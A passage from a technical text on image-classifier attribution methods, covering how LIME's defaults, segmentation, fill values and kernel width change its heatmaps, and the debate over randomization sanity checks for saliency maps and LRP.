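2. Draw many random masks. A mask has one entry per superpixel: 1 keeps the superpixel and 0 removes it.
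3. Make a copy of the image for each mask, with a fill value in place of the removed superpixels.
4. Run the network on every copy and record the score of the class.
5. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the mask.

The linear model is called the surrogate. For a mask z over d superpixels it has the form

g(z) = b0 + b1z1 + … + bdzd

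The coefficient b_j is the attribution of superpixel j. It estimates how much the score changes when the superpixel's own content replaces the fill, averaged over many states of the other superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the surrogate that minimizes

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the network's score for the copy made from mask z, π(z) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weights come from an exponential kernel,

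π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. With a small σ, only copies that keep most of the image count.

The penalty in the 2016 paper is a strict limit of K superpixels in the surrogate, with K set to 10 in the image example. Trying every possible set of ten would take too long, so the algorithm picks the superpixels with lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. It then refits the coefficients of the chosen superpixels by ordinary least squares.

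### Where the software departs from the paper

Most people run the LIME package rather than the published algorithm, and the two differ at almost every step. The right-hand column below combines the package's documentation with descriptions of its code in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) and *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020).

| Step | 2016 paper | LIME package, default |
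|---|---|---|
| Fill value | gray | the superpixel's own mean color |
| Drawing a mask | the number of kept superpixels varies evenly | one coin flip per superpixel |
| Distance D | Euclidean, for images | cosine distance between masks |
| Kernel | exp(−D²/σ²) | the square root of that, with σ = 0.25 |
| Linear model | at most K superpixels | ridge regression on all superpixels |

Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the error, which shrinks all the coefficients but sets none of them to zero. The package uses λ = 1 and 1,000 masks.

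With cosine distance, the default kernel width of 0.25 is much wider than it looks. The distance between a mask and the full image is 1 minus the square root of the share of superpixels kept, so a copy that has lost half its superpixels gets a weight of 0.50, and one that has lost 90% gets 0.02. If each of 100 superpixels is kept with probability 0.5, about 96% of masks keep between 40 and 60, and their weights range only from 0.34 to 0.67. The surrogate is meant to be local, but it mostly describes how the network treats images with about half their content missing.

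Other packages have different defaults. DIANNA's *lime_image* wraps the same code but sets the kernel width to 25 and draws 5,000 masks. Xplique's *Lime* draws 150 masks and uses the Euclidean distance, a kernel width of 45 and a ridge penalty of 2. "LIME with default settings" is therefore not enough detail for readers to repeat a paper's method.

The LIME package's images can also be misleading. According to the documentation of VisuaLIME, an alternative visualization tool, the package sets a colored segment's opacity by the brightest color value inside it and ignores the segment's coefficient. Drawing the heatmap directly from the coefficients is safer.

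### The three-patch network

The three patches are the superpixels, and gray replaces any masked patch. There are only eight possible masks, so no sampling is necessary, and the table of eight scores already contains all the data.

If every mask has the same weight and there is no penalty, each coefficient is the mean score with the patch minus the mean score without it. For patch 1, the four scores with the patch are 4, 7, 1 and 4 (mean 4), and the four without it are 0, 3, 1 and 2 (mean 1.5), so the coefficient is 2.5. Patch 2 has the same two means and the same coefficient. For patch 3, the mean is 2 with the patch and 3.5 without it, so the coefficient is −1.5. The intercept is 1.

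The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces. Here it is about 0.83. The surrogate predicts 4.5 for the full image, whose score is 4, and −0.5 for the image with only patch 3, whose score is 1.

As the kernel narrows, the full image keeps its weight of 1, the three masks that remove one patch get less weight, and the weights of the others soon become negligible. In the limit, the surrogate passes exactly through the four points with the largest weights, so its coefficients are the drops in the model's output from removing each patch alone: 2, 3 and −3.

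The kernel width therefore decides the order of patches 1 and 2. If v is the weight of a mask that keeps two patches and u the weight of a mask that keeps one, then

b2 − b1 = (v − u) / (v + u)

With equal weights the patches tie. Any narrower kernel makes v larger than u and puts patch 2 ahead, by up to 1 point.

| Settings | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.83 |
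| LIME package's kernel, σ = 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.52 | −2.52 | 0.92 |
| Very narrow kernel | 2 | 3 | −3 | near 1 |
| Equal weights, ridge penalty of 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | −1 | 0.74 |
| Equal weights, fill at half brightness | 1.75 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0.96 |

A kernel width of 25, as in DIANNA, gives all samples practically equal weight if the cosine distance is still used. Two people running nominally the same code on the same network would then get different answers about whether patches 1 and 2 matter equally.

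R² can't be used to decide which row is right. It rises as the kernel narrows because the surrogate has fewer points to match, and a surrogate with four coefficients can always match four points. The rows describe different things, so readers need to know which one they are looking at. The narrow-kernel numbers can also be computed without LIME by removing each superpixel in turn, which for 60 superpixels takes 61 runs of the network rather than 1,000.

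### What the coefficients settle on

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out where LIME's coefficients end up as the number of masks grows. They prove that the coefficients settle around fixed values that depend only on the network, the image and the settings. For a very wide kernel the formula is

b_j = 2 × (mean score when superpixel j is present − mean score over all masks)

For patch 1 this is 2 × (4 − 2.75) = 2.5, as before.

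In the limit, and without a penalty, the explanation of a sum is also the sum of the explanations. The three-patch score is 2h1 + h2. With equal weights, LIME gives the three patches coefficients of 2.5, 1.5 and −2.5 for 2h1, and 0, 1 and 1 for h2. Patch 3's coefficient of −1.5 is therefore the sum of −2.5 through h1 and 1 through h2, which someone with access only to the final score could not separate.

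This additivity applies to the logit, which is a sum over neurons, but not to the probability computed from it. The LIME package is designed for probabilities, but its regression also works with logits. Using logits keeps the additivity and makes the result easier to compare with LRP.

Garreau and Mardaoui also linked LIME to integrated gradients, another attribution method. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a filled-in image to the original, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. For a linear model, summing integrated gradients over each superpixel gives exactly LIME's coefficients. For real networks, they compared the top five superpixels from each method using the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

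| Network | Jaccard index, top five superpixels |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, small images | 0.99 |
| 12 layers, small images | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2, photographs | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121, photographs | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3, photographs | 0.35 |

Two random lists would score about 0.05, so the overlap is greater than chance. But a score of 0.35 means the lists share only two or three superpixels out of five, and Garreau and Mardaoui report that the values of the coefficients differ considerably.

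In the three-patch network, LIME and integrated gradients agree on the signs of the attributions but not on their sizes. One reason is that LIME's masks switch patches separately, and some masks turn h1 off. Along the integrated gradients path from an all-gray image to 111, all patches brighten together and h1 stays active throughout, which gives attributions of 4, 3 and −3.

### Segmentation

A LIME explanation can assign importance only to whole superpixels. By default, the package finds them with quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point with three color coordinates and two position coordinates and groups points that lie close together.

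Garreau and Mardaoui analyze a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel in a given shape is lit, and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If it spreads over p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1) with a wide kernel, so with five superpixels each gets about 1/16. Each additional superpixel halves the coefficients, even if it contains only a sliver of the shape. An object that the segmentation cuts into many pieces can therefore look unimportant.

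Merging patches can also hide evidence against the class. Suppose the segmentation joins patches 1 and 3 of the small network into one superpixel. The four remaining masks have scores of 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the surrogate fits them perfectly (R² = 1), with a coefficient of 1 for the merged superpixel and 3 for patch 2. The merged superpixel now appears to mildly support the class, even though it contains the strongest evidence against it.

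The effect is large on scanned documents. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* explains a ResNet-50 classifier's predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, with up to 8,000 masks per explanation. It tries quickshift, SLIC (another superpixel algorithm), boxes around the text that a character-recognition program found, rectangular grids, and combinations of boxes and grids. It measures consistency as the rank correlation between runs with different random masks.

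| Segmentation | Consistency | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes with a 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Text boxes with a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The number of regions seems to matter at least as much as whether they follow the structure of the document, because with fewer regions LIME has fewer coefficients to estimate from the same masks. The paper attributes the improvement to regions that follow the structure, but this can't fully explain it, since the most consistent segmentation is a plain grid that ignores the text.

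Alignment does affect what the explanation reveals. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that indicate the class, and earlier studies cited in the paper found that classifiers lose accuracy when the codes are covered. In a sample of 60 documents, the explanation based on text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15 documents, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the background around it. Someone using standard LIME to look for shortcuts would have missed the code in most of these 15 documents.

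Automatic segmentation also works poorly on noisy images and partly hidden objects. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets the user outline regions, such as a skin lesion, by hand. This helps when the user has a specific suspicion to test, but it also builds the user's expectations into the explanation, because a shortcut outside the outlined regions may end up in a superpixel that hides it.

### Fill value

A superpixel's coefficient compares its content with whatever replaces it. For a linear model, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the coefficient is the sum over the superpixel's pixels of

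weight × (pixel value − fill value)

The default fill replaces a superpixel with its mean color, so a superpixel of uniform color doesn't change and gets a coefficient of zero, however large its weights are. Sokol and Flach doubt the best-known LIME example for this reason, because snow filled with its mean color still looks like snow. In that example, the snow in the explanation is taken to show that a classifier separates huskies from wolves by the background.

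Sokol and Flach also measured the effect of the fill color on a photograph that the InceptionV3 network classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. They hid everything except the most important of 11 segments. With mean-color fill, the probability was still 77%, partly because the filled segments preserved the outlines of the dog. With black fill, it was 9%, and the network gave Siberian husky a higher probability. Changing the fill also swapped the top two segments in the LIME explanation, although both runs used the same masks. Their coefficients were 0.41 and 0.33 with mean color, and 0.30 and 0.33 with black.

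The fill value can change how the patches rank in the small network too. If removed patches keep half their brightness instead of turning gray, the coefficients with equal weights are 1.75, 1.25 and −1.25, so patch 1 now ranks first. The partial fill turns off h1 less often, so the result is closer to the gradient, which also ranks patch 1 first.

No simple fill works for every image. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight on a photograph of a band-aid, including black, the mean color of the image and the mean color of neighboring superpixels. LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them.

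A generative model can also fill the hidden regions with plausible content. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) introduced this approach as LIME-G in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. Lindl and colleagues replaced its inpainting network with a newer one called LaMa. They measured the distance between the altered images and real photographs in a classifier's internal features, where lower scores mean closer. LaMa scored 6.7, mean color 30.5 and their version of LIME-G 56.5, so the older generative fill was less realistic than mean color by this measure.

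Better-looking copies led to only slightly better explanations. The test cropped each image to the region that the explanation marked and checked whether the classifier still recognized it. Lower scores are better, and on 100 images the best LaMa setting averaged −1.82, compared with −1.63 for ordinary LIME. This difference is small next to the variation between images, since the middle half of the scores spanned about 1.1 points. The test also favors compact explanations, even when the network's evidence is spread out. Each explanation took about 12 seconds with LaMa, compared with 4 seconds for ordinary LIME.

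A generative fill can redraw the object it is supposed to remove. In one photograph, LaMa redrew the rose hips because a few of their pixels remained at the edge of the mask. Lindl and colleagues had to widen the masks by several pixels to prevent this. The fill also depends on which other superpixels are missing, so the same superpixel can be filled differently in each copy. Lindl and colleagues suspect this is one reason repeated runs agreed with each other less than runs of ordinary LIME did.

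For most purposes, two fills that are quick to compute, such as mean color and black, are more informative than one that is slow to compute. If a superpixel ranks highly with both, its rank does not depend on the replacement color. If it ranks highly with only one, anyone reporting the explanation should state which color was used.

### Kernel width and penalty

A narrow kernel gives significant weight only to masked copies close to the original image. This keeps the explanation local, but masks that keep or hide each superpixel with equal probability almost never produce such copies. With so little total weight on the data, the regression's penalty dominates the fit and shrinks the coefficients toward zero.

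The ridge penalty has to be small compared with the total weight of the masks, and using many masks does not guarantee that. For the small network, a penalty of 1 shrinks every coefficient by a third with eight equally weighted masks, and by about 0.4% with 1,000 random masks of weight 1. If each of those 1,000 masks had a weight of only 0.001, the coefficients would shrink to a fifth of their size.

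Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found that LIME explanations can vary widely with the random seed. They explained a ResNet18 network's predictions for 100 photographs, using ten seeds for each. At a kernel width of 0.25, the top 20 superpixels from two runs had a Jaccard index of about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 masks. R² was close to zero, so the surrogates were nearly constant and explained almost none of the variation in the network's output.

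Their kernel, however, uses the Euclidean distance, so removing a single superpixel reduces the weight to e^(−16), or about one ten-millionth. With the package's cosine distance, removing one superpixel out of 20 leaves a weight of 0.995. A kernel width can therefore be interpreted only together with its distance measure. Lindl and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings ten times on each of 100 images, with the segmentation fixed. They measured agreement on the ten most important superpixels with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement among rankings to 1 for identical ones, and found an average of 0.89. The networks and measures differ, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the finding of severe instability should not be applied to the package's defaults without checking.

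GLIME draws masks near the original image instead of drawing them everywhere and giving most of them no weight. The paper proves that this gives the same explanation with far fewer samples. However, the reported stability at σ = 0.25 is hard to interpret. By the paper's formula, each superpixel is kept with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), which is about 0.9999999 at that width, so a few hundred masks would almost certainly all leave the image unchanged. Runs that never change the image agree perfectly but contain no information about it. At σ = 1 the probability is 0.73, and the method works as intended.

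Another version of GLIME adds random noise to the image, so it needs no fill value. It measures how the score changes when the image changes slightly, which makes it more like a gradient than a removal method. When ten participants rated how well the explanations matched their intuition on a five-point scale, GLIME scored 3.37 and LIME 2.96, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

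### Number of masks

Quadrupling the number of masks halves the random error in the coefficients. In the small network with equal weights, 1,000 random masks leave a typical error of about 0.05 in each coefficient. This is too small to matter for patch 3, but it means that patches 1 and 2, which should tie, can swap order from one run to the next. Garreau and Mardaoui's proof includes a sufficient number of masks, but with the default kernel width that number contains the factor e^64, which makes it too large to use in practice.

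More masks cannot help when nearly all of them produce the same score. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hyena that ResNet-50 recognizes with a probability of 99%. As the number of superpixels rose from 50 to 200, more and more of the half-masked copies got a hyena probability near zero. The regression then had almost no variation in the scores to fit, and the heatmap faded to a nearly uniform color.

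Rashid and colleagues suggest picking a random share for each mask and keeping about that share of the superpixels. The 2016 paper used similar sampling, but the package dropped it. A correction factor then restores the original balance between masks. On 150 photographs with 1,000 masks each, the scores covered a wider range, the coefficients differed more from one another, and R² was higher on average.

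The correction factor cancels much of the effect of the new sampling. With 50 superpixels, it gives a mask that keeps 40 of them about 12,000 times less weight than a mask that keeps 25. The extra copies near the original therefore barely affect the fit, and there are fewer of the heavily weighted copies that keep about half the superpixels. Greater contrast between coefficients could then be partly noise, and agreement between separate runs would have been a better test. It is simpler to start with fewer superpixels, or to explain the logit, which may still vary when the probability is stuck near zero.

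### What a surrogate on superpixels cannot express

LIME cannot explain some model behavior, whatever its settings. The original paper gives the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The heatmap can fail to reveal the role of the sepia tone in two ways, depending on the fill color. If each removed superpixel is filled with its mean color, it stays sepia, so the score hardly changes and every coefficient is close to zero. If it is filled with gray, each removal weakens the tint a little, so the explanation spreads thinly over the whole picture.

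A linear surrogate also cannot show that the effect of one region depends on another, as the effect of patch 3 does in the small network. Sokol and Flach found such a dependence in the dog photograph. The second most important segment had a coefficient of about 0.3, but it largely duplicated the most important one, so adding it when that one was already visible raised the probability only from 77% to 81%.

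Their alternative, LIMEtree, replaces the linear model with a small decision tree that splits on whether certain superpixels are present and gives class probabilities at the end of each branch. It can represent combinations of superpixels and cover several classes at once. The tree also gives each superpixel an importance score that can be plotted as a heatmap, but the score has no sign, so it does not show whether the superpixel counts for or against a class.

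### Checking a run

A few extra runs reveal most of the problems above.

**Repeating the explanation with new seeds** shows which superpixels keep their rank, and ten runs are enough. The LIME package has one seed for the random masks and another for the segmentation. If the user sets neither, both the masks and the segmentation can change between runs. Keeping the segmentation fixed isolates the noise from the masks. Sokol and Flach point out that fixing both seeds makes the result repeatable but not more reliable.

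**A LIME explanation should include the surrogate's fit.** Ribeiro and colleagues recommended in 2016 that users see an estimate of how well the surrogate matches the network, and the package returns R² with every explanation. If R² is near zero, the coefficients should not be shown. A high R² is less conclusive, because a surrogate with many coefficients can also fit noise. This may have happened in the document study, where R² rose from 0.24 to 0.29 as the grid became finer while consistency fell from 0.76 to 0.62. Computing R² on masks not used in the fit avoids this problem.

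**Comparing the surrogate's prediction with the network's output on the original image shows how well the surrogate fits there.** The package also returns this prediction. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME systematically fails to match the network's output on the input it is explaining. In the small network with equal weights, the gap is 0.5 (4.5 against 4). If the gap is large compared with the coefficients, the surrogate approximates the network better on masked copies than on the original image.

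**Changing the segmentation and the fill.** Coefficients from different segmentations don't correspond one to one, so the comparison has to be between heatmaps, to see whether the same part of the image stands out with half as many superpixels or with a plain grid. If the suspected cause is small, such as a tag or a code, at least one segmentation should give it its own region.

A reader can interpret the heatmap only if the caption gives the package, the segmentation and number of superpixels, the fill, the distance and kernel width, the number of masks, the penalty, and whether the score was a logit or a probability.

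## Testing whether the explanation changes when the network is randomized

A heatmap that explains a network must depend on that network. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers erases everything the network learned, so a heatmap that hardly changes afterwards wasn't showing much of what the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. LRP often does poorly on them, and several of its developers have argued that the tests are at fault.

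### The two tests

The first test randomizes the weights:

1. Compute the heatmap of the trained network for one image and one class.
2. Give the top layer new random weights and compute the heatmap again for the same image and class.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained layer is left.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

Another version randomizes a single layer and leaves the rest trained, which shows how much the heatmap depends on that layer.

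The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network of the same design from scratch until the network gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network can do this only by memorizing, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The test then compares the new network's heatmaps with the original network's on the same new images. If shuffling the diagnoses in a set of CT scans leaves the heatmaps unchanged, they don't show how a scan relates to its diagnosis. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test only on small networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothing.

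Three measures compare the two heatmaps. Rank correlation measures how similarly the pixels are ranked in both. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the average, spread and pattern of values in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. The third measure correlates histograms of gradients, which record the directions in which brightness changes in each part of a heatmap, so it responds mainly to outlines. To calibrate the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient heatmaps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and every measure was within 0.002 of zero.

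### What passed and what failed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the backward pass, which gives crisp, attractive heatmaps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation result by the Grad-CAM map. For an X-ray from a contest on estimating children's bone age, guided backpropagation produced almost the same heatmap from a trained network as from one with random weights.

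Suppose randomization changes the weight of h1 in the three-patch network's score from 2 to −2. For the image 111, the gradient changes from 4, 3 and −3 to −4, −1 and 5. Guided backpropagation discards h1's signal, which is now negative, and returns 0, 1 and 1. In a deep network it does this at every layer, and only the positive part of the change in the weights reaches the explanation.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. On Inception v3, the large photograph classifier in the study, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed near the top of the chart during randomization, next to that of guided backpropagation. So even Grad-CAM's result depended on which measure was used.

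Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, on the same photographs. Its output strongly resembled several of the heatmaps, especially those from guided backpropagation. They explain the resemblance with a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighboring positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform area, the ReLU is active at every position or at none, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active positions changes and the gradient changes with it, which makes the outline visible even when the filter weights are random.

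### How signs and the input affect the verdict

Gradient times input and integrated gradients appeared to respond strongly to the weights only when the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. After several of the 17 blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, a viewer could still make out the bird in the heatmap. SSIM, the histogram measure and the rank correlation of absolute values all stayed well above zero. The rank correlation of signed values, however, dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

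The bird stays visible after randomization because both methods multiply by the input. A pixel with value zero gets zero attribution whatever the weights are, so a digit on a black background stays visible even if the gradient is noise. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect by computing integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the multiplication. Without the multiplication, SSIM after randomization was almost half as high. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that gradient times input showed the bird in a photograph no matter which single layer of VGG-19 was randomized.

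This kind of persistence is sometimes correct. In the image 110, patch 3 is gray and contributes nothing to the score under any weights, so a method that divides the score among the patches should always give it zero. The surviving outline still makes the heatmap misleading, because it comes from the photograph and not from the training.

Keeping the signs makes the average correlation zero, however much of the heatmap survives randomization. Random weights are as likely to be positive as negative, and reversing the sign of every weight in the top layer reverses the sign of every value of gradient times input. Each random draw therefore has an equally likely counterpart with the opposite correlation.

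In the three-patch network, LRP-0 gives the patches of 111 relevances of 4, 3 and −3. If the two top weights are redrawn from a normal distribution centered on zero, the patches keep this order in 37.5% of draws and reverse it in another 37.5%. The average signed rank correlation is 0, even though three draws out of four preserve or reverse the whole ranking. For example, if the weights become −2 and −1, the relevances become −4, −3 and 3, and the rank correlation is −1 with signs and 1 with absolute values. A report of this test should therefore show the spread of signed correlations over several draws as well as the average.

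### Which LRP rules were tested, and LIME

The 2018 study provides little direct evidence about LRP. It tested LRP-ε only on handwritten digits, in one appendix figure, and did not test LRP-γ, LRP-αβ or any composite. It cites LIME but does not test it.

Some of the results still apply to LRP. Without biases, LRP-0 is gradient times input, so it should show the same difference between results for signed and absolute values, as should LRP-ε with a tiny ε. We can't infer the same for LRP-α1β0, which behaves differently. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf reported in 2020 that many LRP rules fail randomization tests.

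Unlike an LRP-0 heatmap, an LRP-α1β0 heatmap can't flip signs when the weights are randomized, so it can change less. For the image 111, patch 2 gets at least as much relevance as patch 3 whenever the top weights produce a positive score, because patch 2 supports both hidden neurons and patch 3 supports only one. The heatmap should change even less in a wide layer, where each input supports many neurons. An input's share of the relevance then averages over many random positive weights and depends mostly on its activation.

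*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), from a Berlin group that includes researchers at the institute where much LRP work originated, reports results for a completely randomized VGG-16. The LRP-ε heatmaps still had a rank correlation of 0.341 with the originals, computed on absolute values, and a histogram similarity of 0.457. On an image transformer, a different kind of network, LRP-α2β1 with a stabilizing constant kept a rank correlation of 0.454, the highest of any method compared. In the paper, these results count as a failure of the heatmaps.

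The same study covers LIME and KernelSHAP, a related masking method. On a ResNet-50 with only random weights, both returned constant heatmaps, and the study set their similarity to the original heatmaps to 0. Both methods therefore pass the test, but almost automatically. LIME uses only the network's scores, so when the scores change, its coefficients generally change too. If masking hardly changes the random network's score, the heatmap is flat. In the three-patch network with equally weighted masks, changing the top weights to −2 and −1 changes LIME's coefficients from 2.5, 2.5 and −1.5 to −2.5, −2.5 and 1.5.

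LIME's superpixels follow the edges of the photograph and stay the same when the network's weights are randomized, so two heatmaps can still share every outline even if their coefficients are unrelated. Comparing the coefficients avoids counting these shared outlines as similarity. LIME's explanations also vary with its random masks, and this variation can be mistaken for sensitivity to the weights unless both runs use the same masks.

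### The result depends on the images and the network

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the original test images made explanation methods likely to fail. An image of a digit on a black background contains only one thing to highlight. A trained network relies on the digit, and a random network may also respond mostly to it, so similar heatmaps for the two networks could both be right. They describe the task as a confounder, a common cause that distorts a comparison, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses.

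To remove the confounder, they designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than an untrained one. In one task, half of the digits are missing their bottom half, and the network has to classify each digit as complete or incomplete. In another, each image joins two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on such pairs to about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both halves when the weights were random. The plain gradient did the same.

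The evidence consists only of example heatmaps for these two methods, without similarity scores. It still refutes the strong claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights, but it doesn't show that the method reveals finer detail, such as which part of the cup the network uses. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the corrected test is so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

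The outcome also depends on the network. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that integrated gradients kept the structure of photographs when Inception was randomized, but changed at once when BERT, a language model, was randomized. Part of the difference comes from the display, because for text they add up the attributions within each word, and positive and negative values cancel. They also suggest that how the random weights are drawn affects some quality scores, but they used only one scheme, so this is a conjecture. Adebayo and colleagues tried two distributions for the random weights and got the same results with both.

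Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* that the result of the randomization test depends more on the network than on the explanation method. They scored heatmaps by eye for 15 detections per combination of network and method, giving higher scores for greater sensitivity to randomization.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
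|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

They read the top row as a sign that EfficientDet-D0 is the most interpretable detector, but they also explain part of the result more simply by noting that it has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to discard and reduces to the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the randomized network produced a checkerboard pattern, and SSIM stayed high because the patterns looked alike even when they had shifted across the image. A similarity score can thus reflect an artifact of the network's design, and detecting this requires looking at the heatmaps.

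### Noise gets the best score

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed criticism. Most of its six authors also wrote the original LRP paper, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their arguments are specific enough to check independently.

The first concerns SSIM. For matching windows A and B of two heatmaps, it is

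SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C1) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C1) × (2σ_AB + C2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)

Here μ is the average value, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance (how much the values in the two windows rise and fall together), and C1 and C2 are small constants. If either window is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the second factor. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance is not negative, zero covariance gives the lowest SSIM in absolute value. They prove the same for rank correlation and show that replacing it with squared differences doesn't help.

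A method that outputs random numbers gets a perfect score on this test. In the 2018 calibration, noise scored zero on every measure, which is the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they do well partly for a reason unrelated to the weights.

This argument is correct. Noise can lower a similarity score, so the test can't be used to rank methods. But the argument doesn't excuse a method that fails, because the absence of noise can't make two heatmaps alike.

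### What survives when the top layers are random

The second argument is that an accurate heatmap should keep some of its structure after randomization. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a trained VGG-16, randomized all the layers above them and computed LRP heatmaps for five random draws. The outline of a fish and details of a hat stayed prominent, while a lake surface and an area of grass stayed irrelevant.

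If the trained lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no top layer can make the score depend on it. Suppose the three-patch network had a fourth patch that neither h1 nor h2 used. Its correct relevance would be zero under any top weights, so a method that changed this value after randomization would be wrong but would do better on the test. If the lower layers respond weakly to an input, its relevance will usually stay low, but a random top layer could amplify the response.

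Binder and colleagues quantify that tendency for a single neuron with random weights. They compare two equally large groups of inputs, one with activations at least three times as strong as the other. By their formula, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total has at most about a 10% chance of matching or exceeding it. Strongly active regions therefore tend to dominate the heatmap both before and after randomization. But the weights that multiply these activations still have random signs, so this explains why the heatmap's outline survives better than it explains why its signs do. Binder and colleagues accept that the problem is worst when the test uses absolute values.

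The third argument concerns skip connections. After Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the originals. LRP traced this to the skip connection, which carried most of the relevance. That relevance hardly changed, while the smaller part passing through the randomized layer changed a great deal. A good explanation should change little when the output changes little.

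That is a sound defense against the version of the test that randomizes one layer at a time. It is much weaker against the version that randomizes layers from the top down, because randomizing the final classification layer first immediately makes the class scores meaningless. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 fell to about 0.1%, the level of chance, after the first randomized layer.

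Neither the second nor the third argument applies to a heatmap that persists when every layer is random, because no trained lower layers are left to preserve anything. Whatever remains of the heatmap must come from the image, the network's design or the explanation method.

### The comparison with occlusion

Binder and colleagues began their study because two tests of attribution methods disagreed. In the first, they ranked the regions of 1,000 photographs by attribution, replaced the top 30 regions one after another with blurred copies, and recorded how fast the class probability fell. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, it fell much faster with guided backpropagation and several LRP variants than with the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The second test, which randomized the network from the top down, ranked the methods in roughly the reverse order.

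They take this as evidence that randomization tests give the wrong methods better scores. This is plausible for LRP, because a method that finds regions affecting the network's output must reflect something about the network. Noisy gradients may locate such regions badly even though they depend on every weight.

The result for guided backpropagation is harder to interpret. Blurring removes edges and fine texture, which guided backpropagation highlights. An edge detector might also do well, because blurring removes the most information from regions with many edges, and object classifiers need edges. The comparison includes no edge detector, so it can't show whether guided backpropagation does well because it reflects what the network computes or only because it highlights edges.

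The two tests also measure different things. Occlusion tests whether the highlighted regions matter to this network, while randomization tests whether the method would highlight other regions for a different network. A fixed heatmap that marks the center of every picture could do fairly well on the first test, because photographers center their subjects, but it would fail the second because it never changes. The disagreement therefore doesn't prove that either test is broken.

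The evidence supports Binder and colleagues' final recommendation, which is to use the similarity score only to check whether randomization has any effect on the explanation, and not to choose between two methods that both pass.

### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs, and the 2024 paper expands on them and also examines the order in which layers are randomized. Randomizing from the bottom up destroys the trained features first, so later layers cannot preserve them. Every method's heatmaps changed more in this order, including those of LRP-α1β0 and guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly, so the order of randomization accounts for how high the similarity scores were more than for which methods scored highest.

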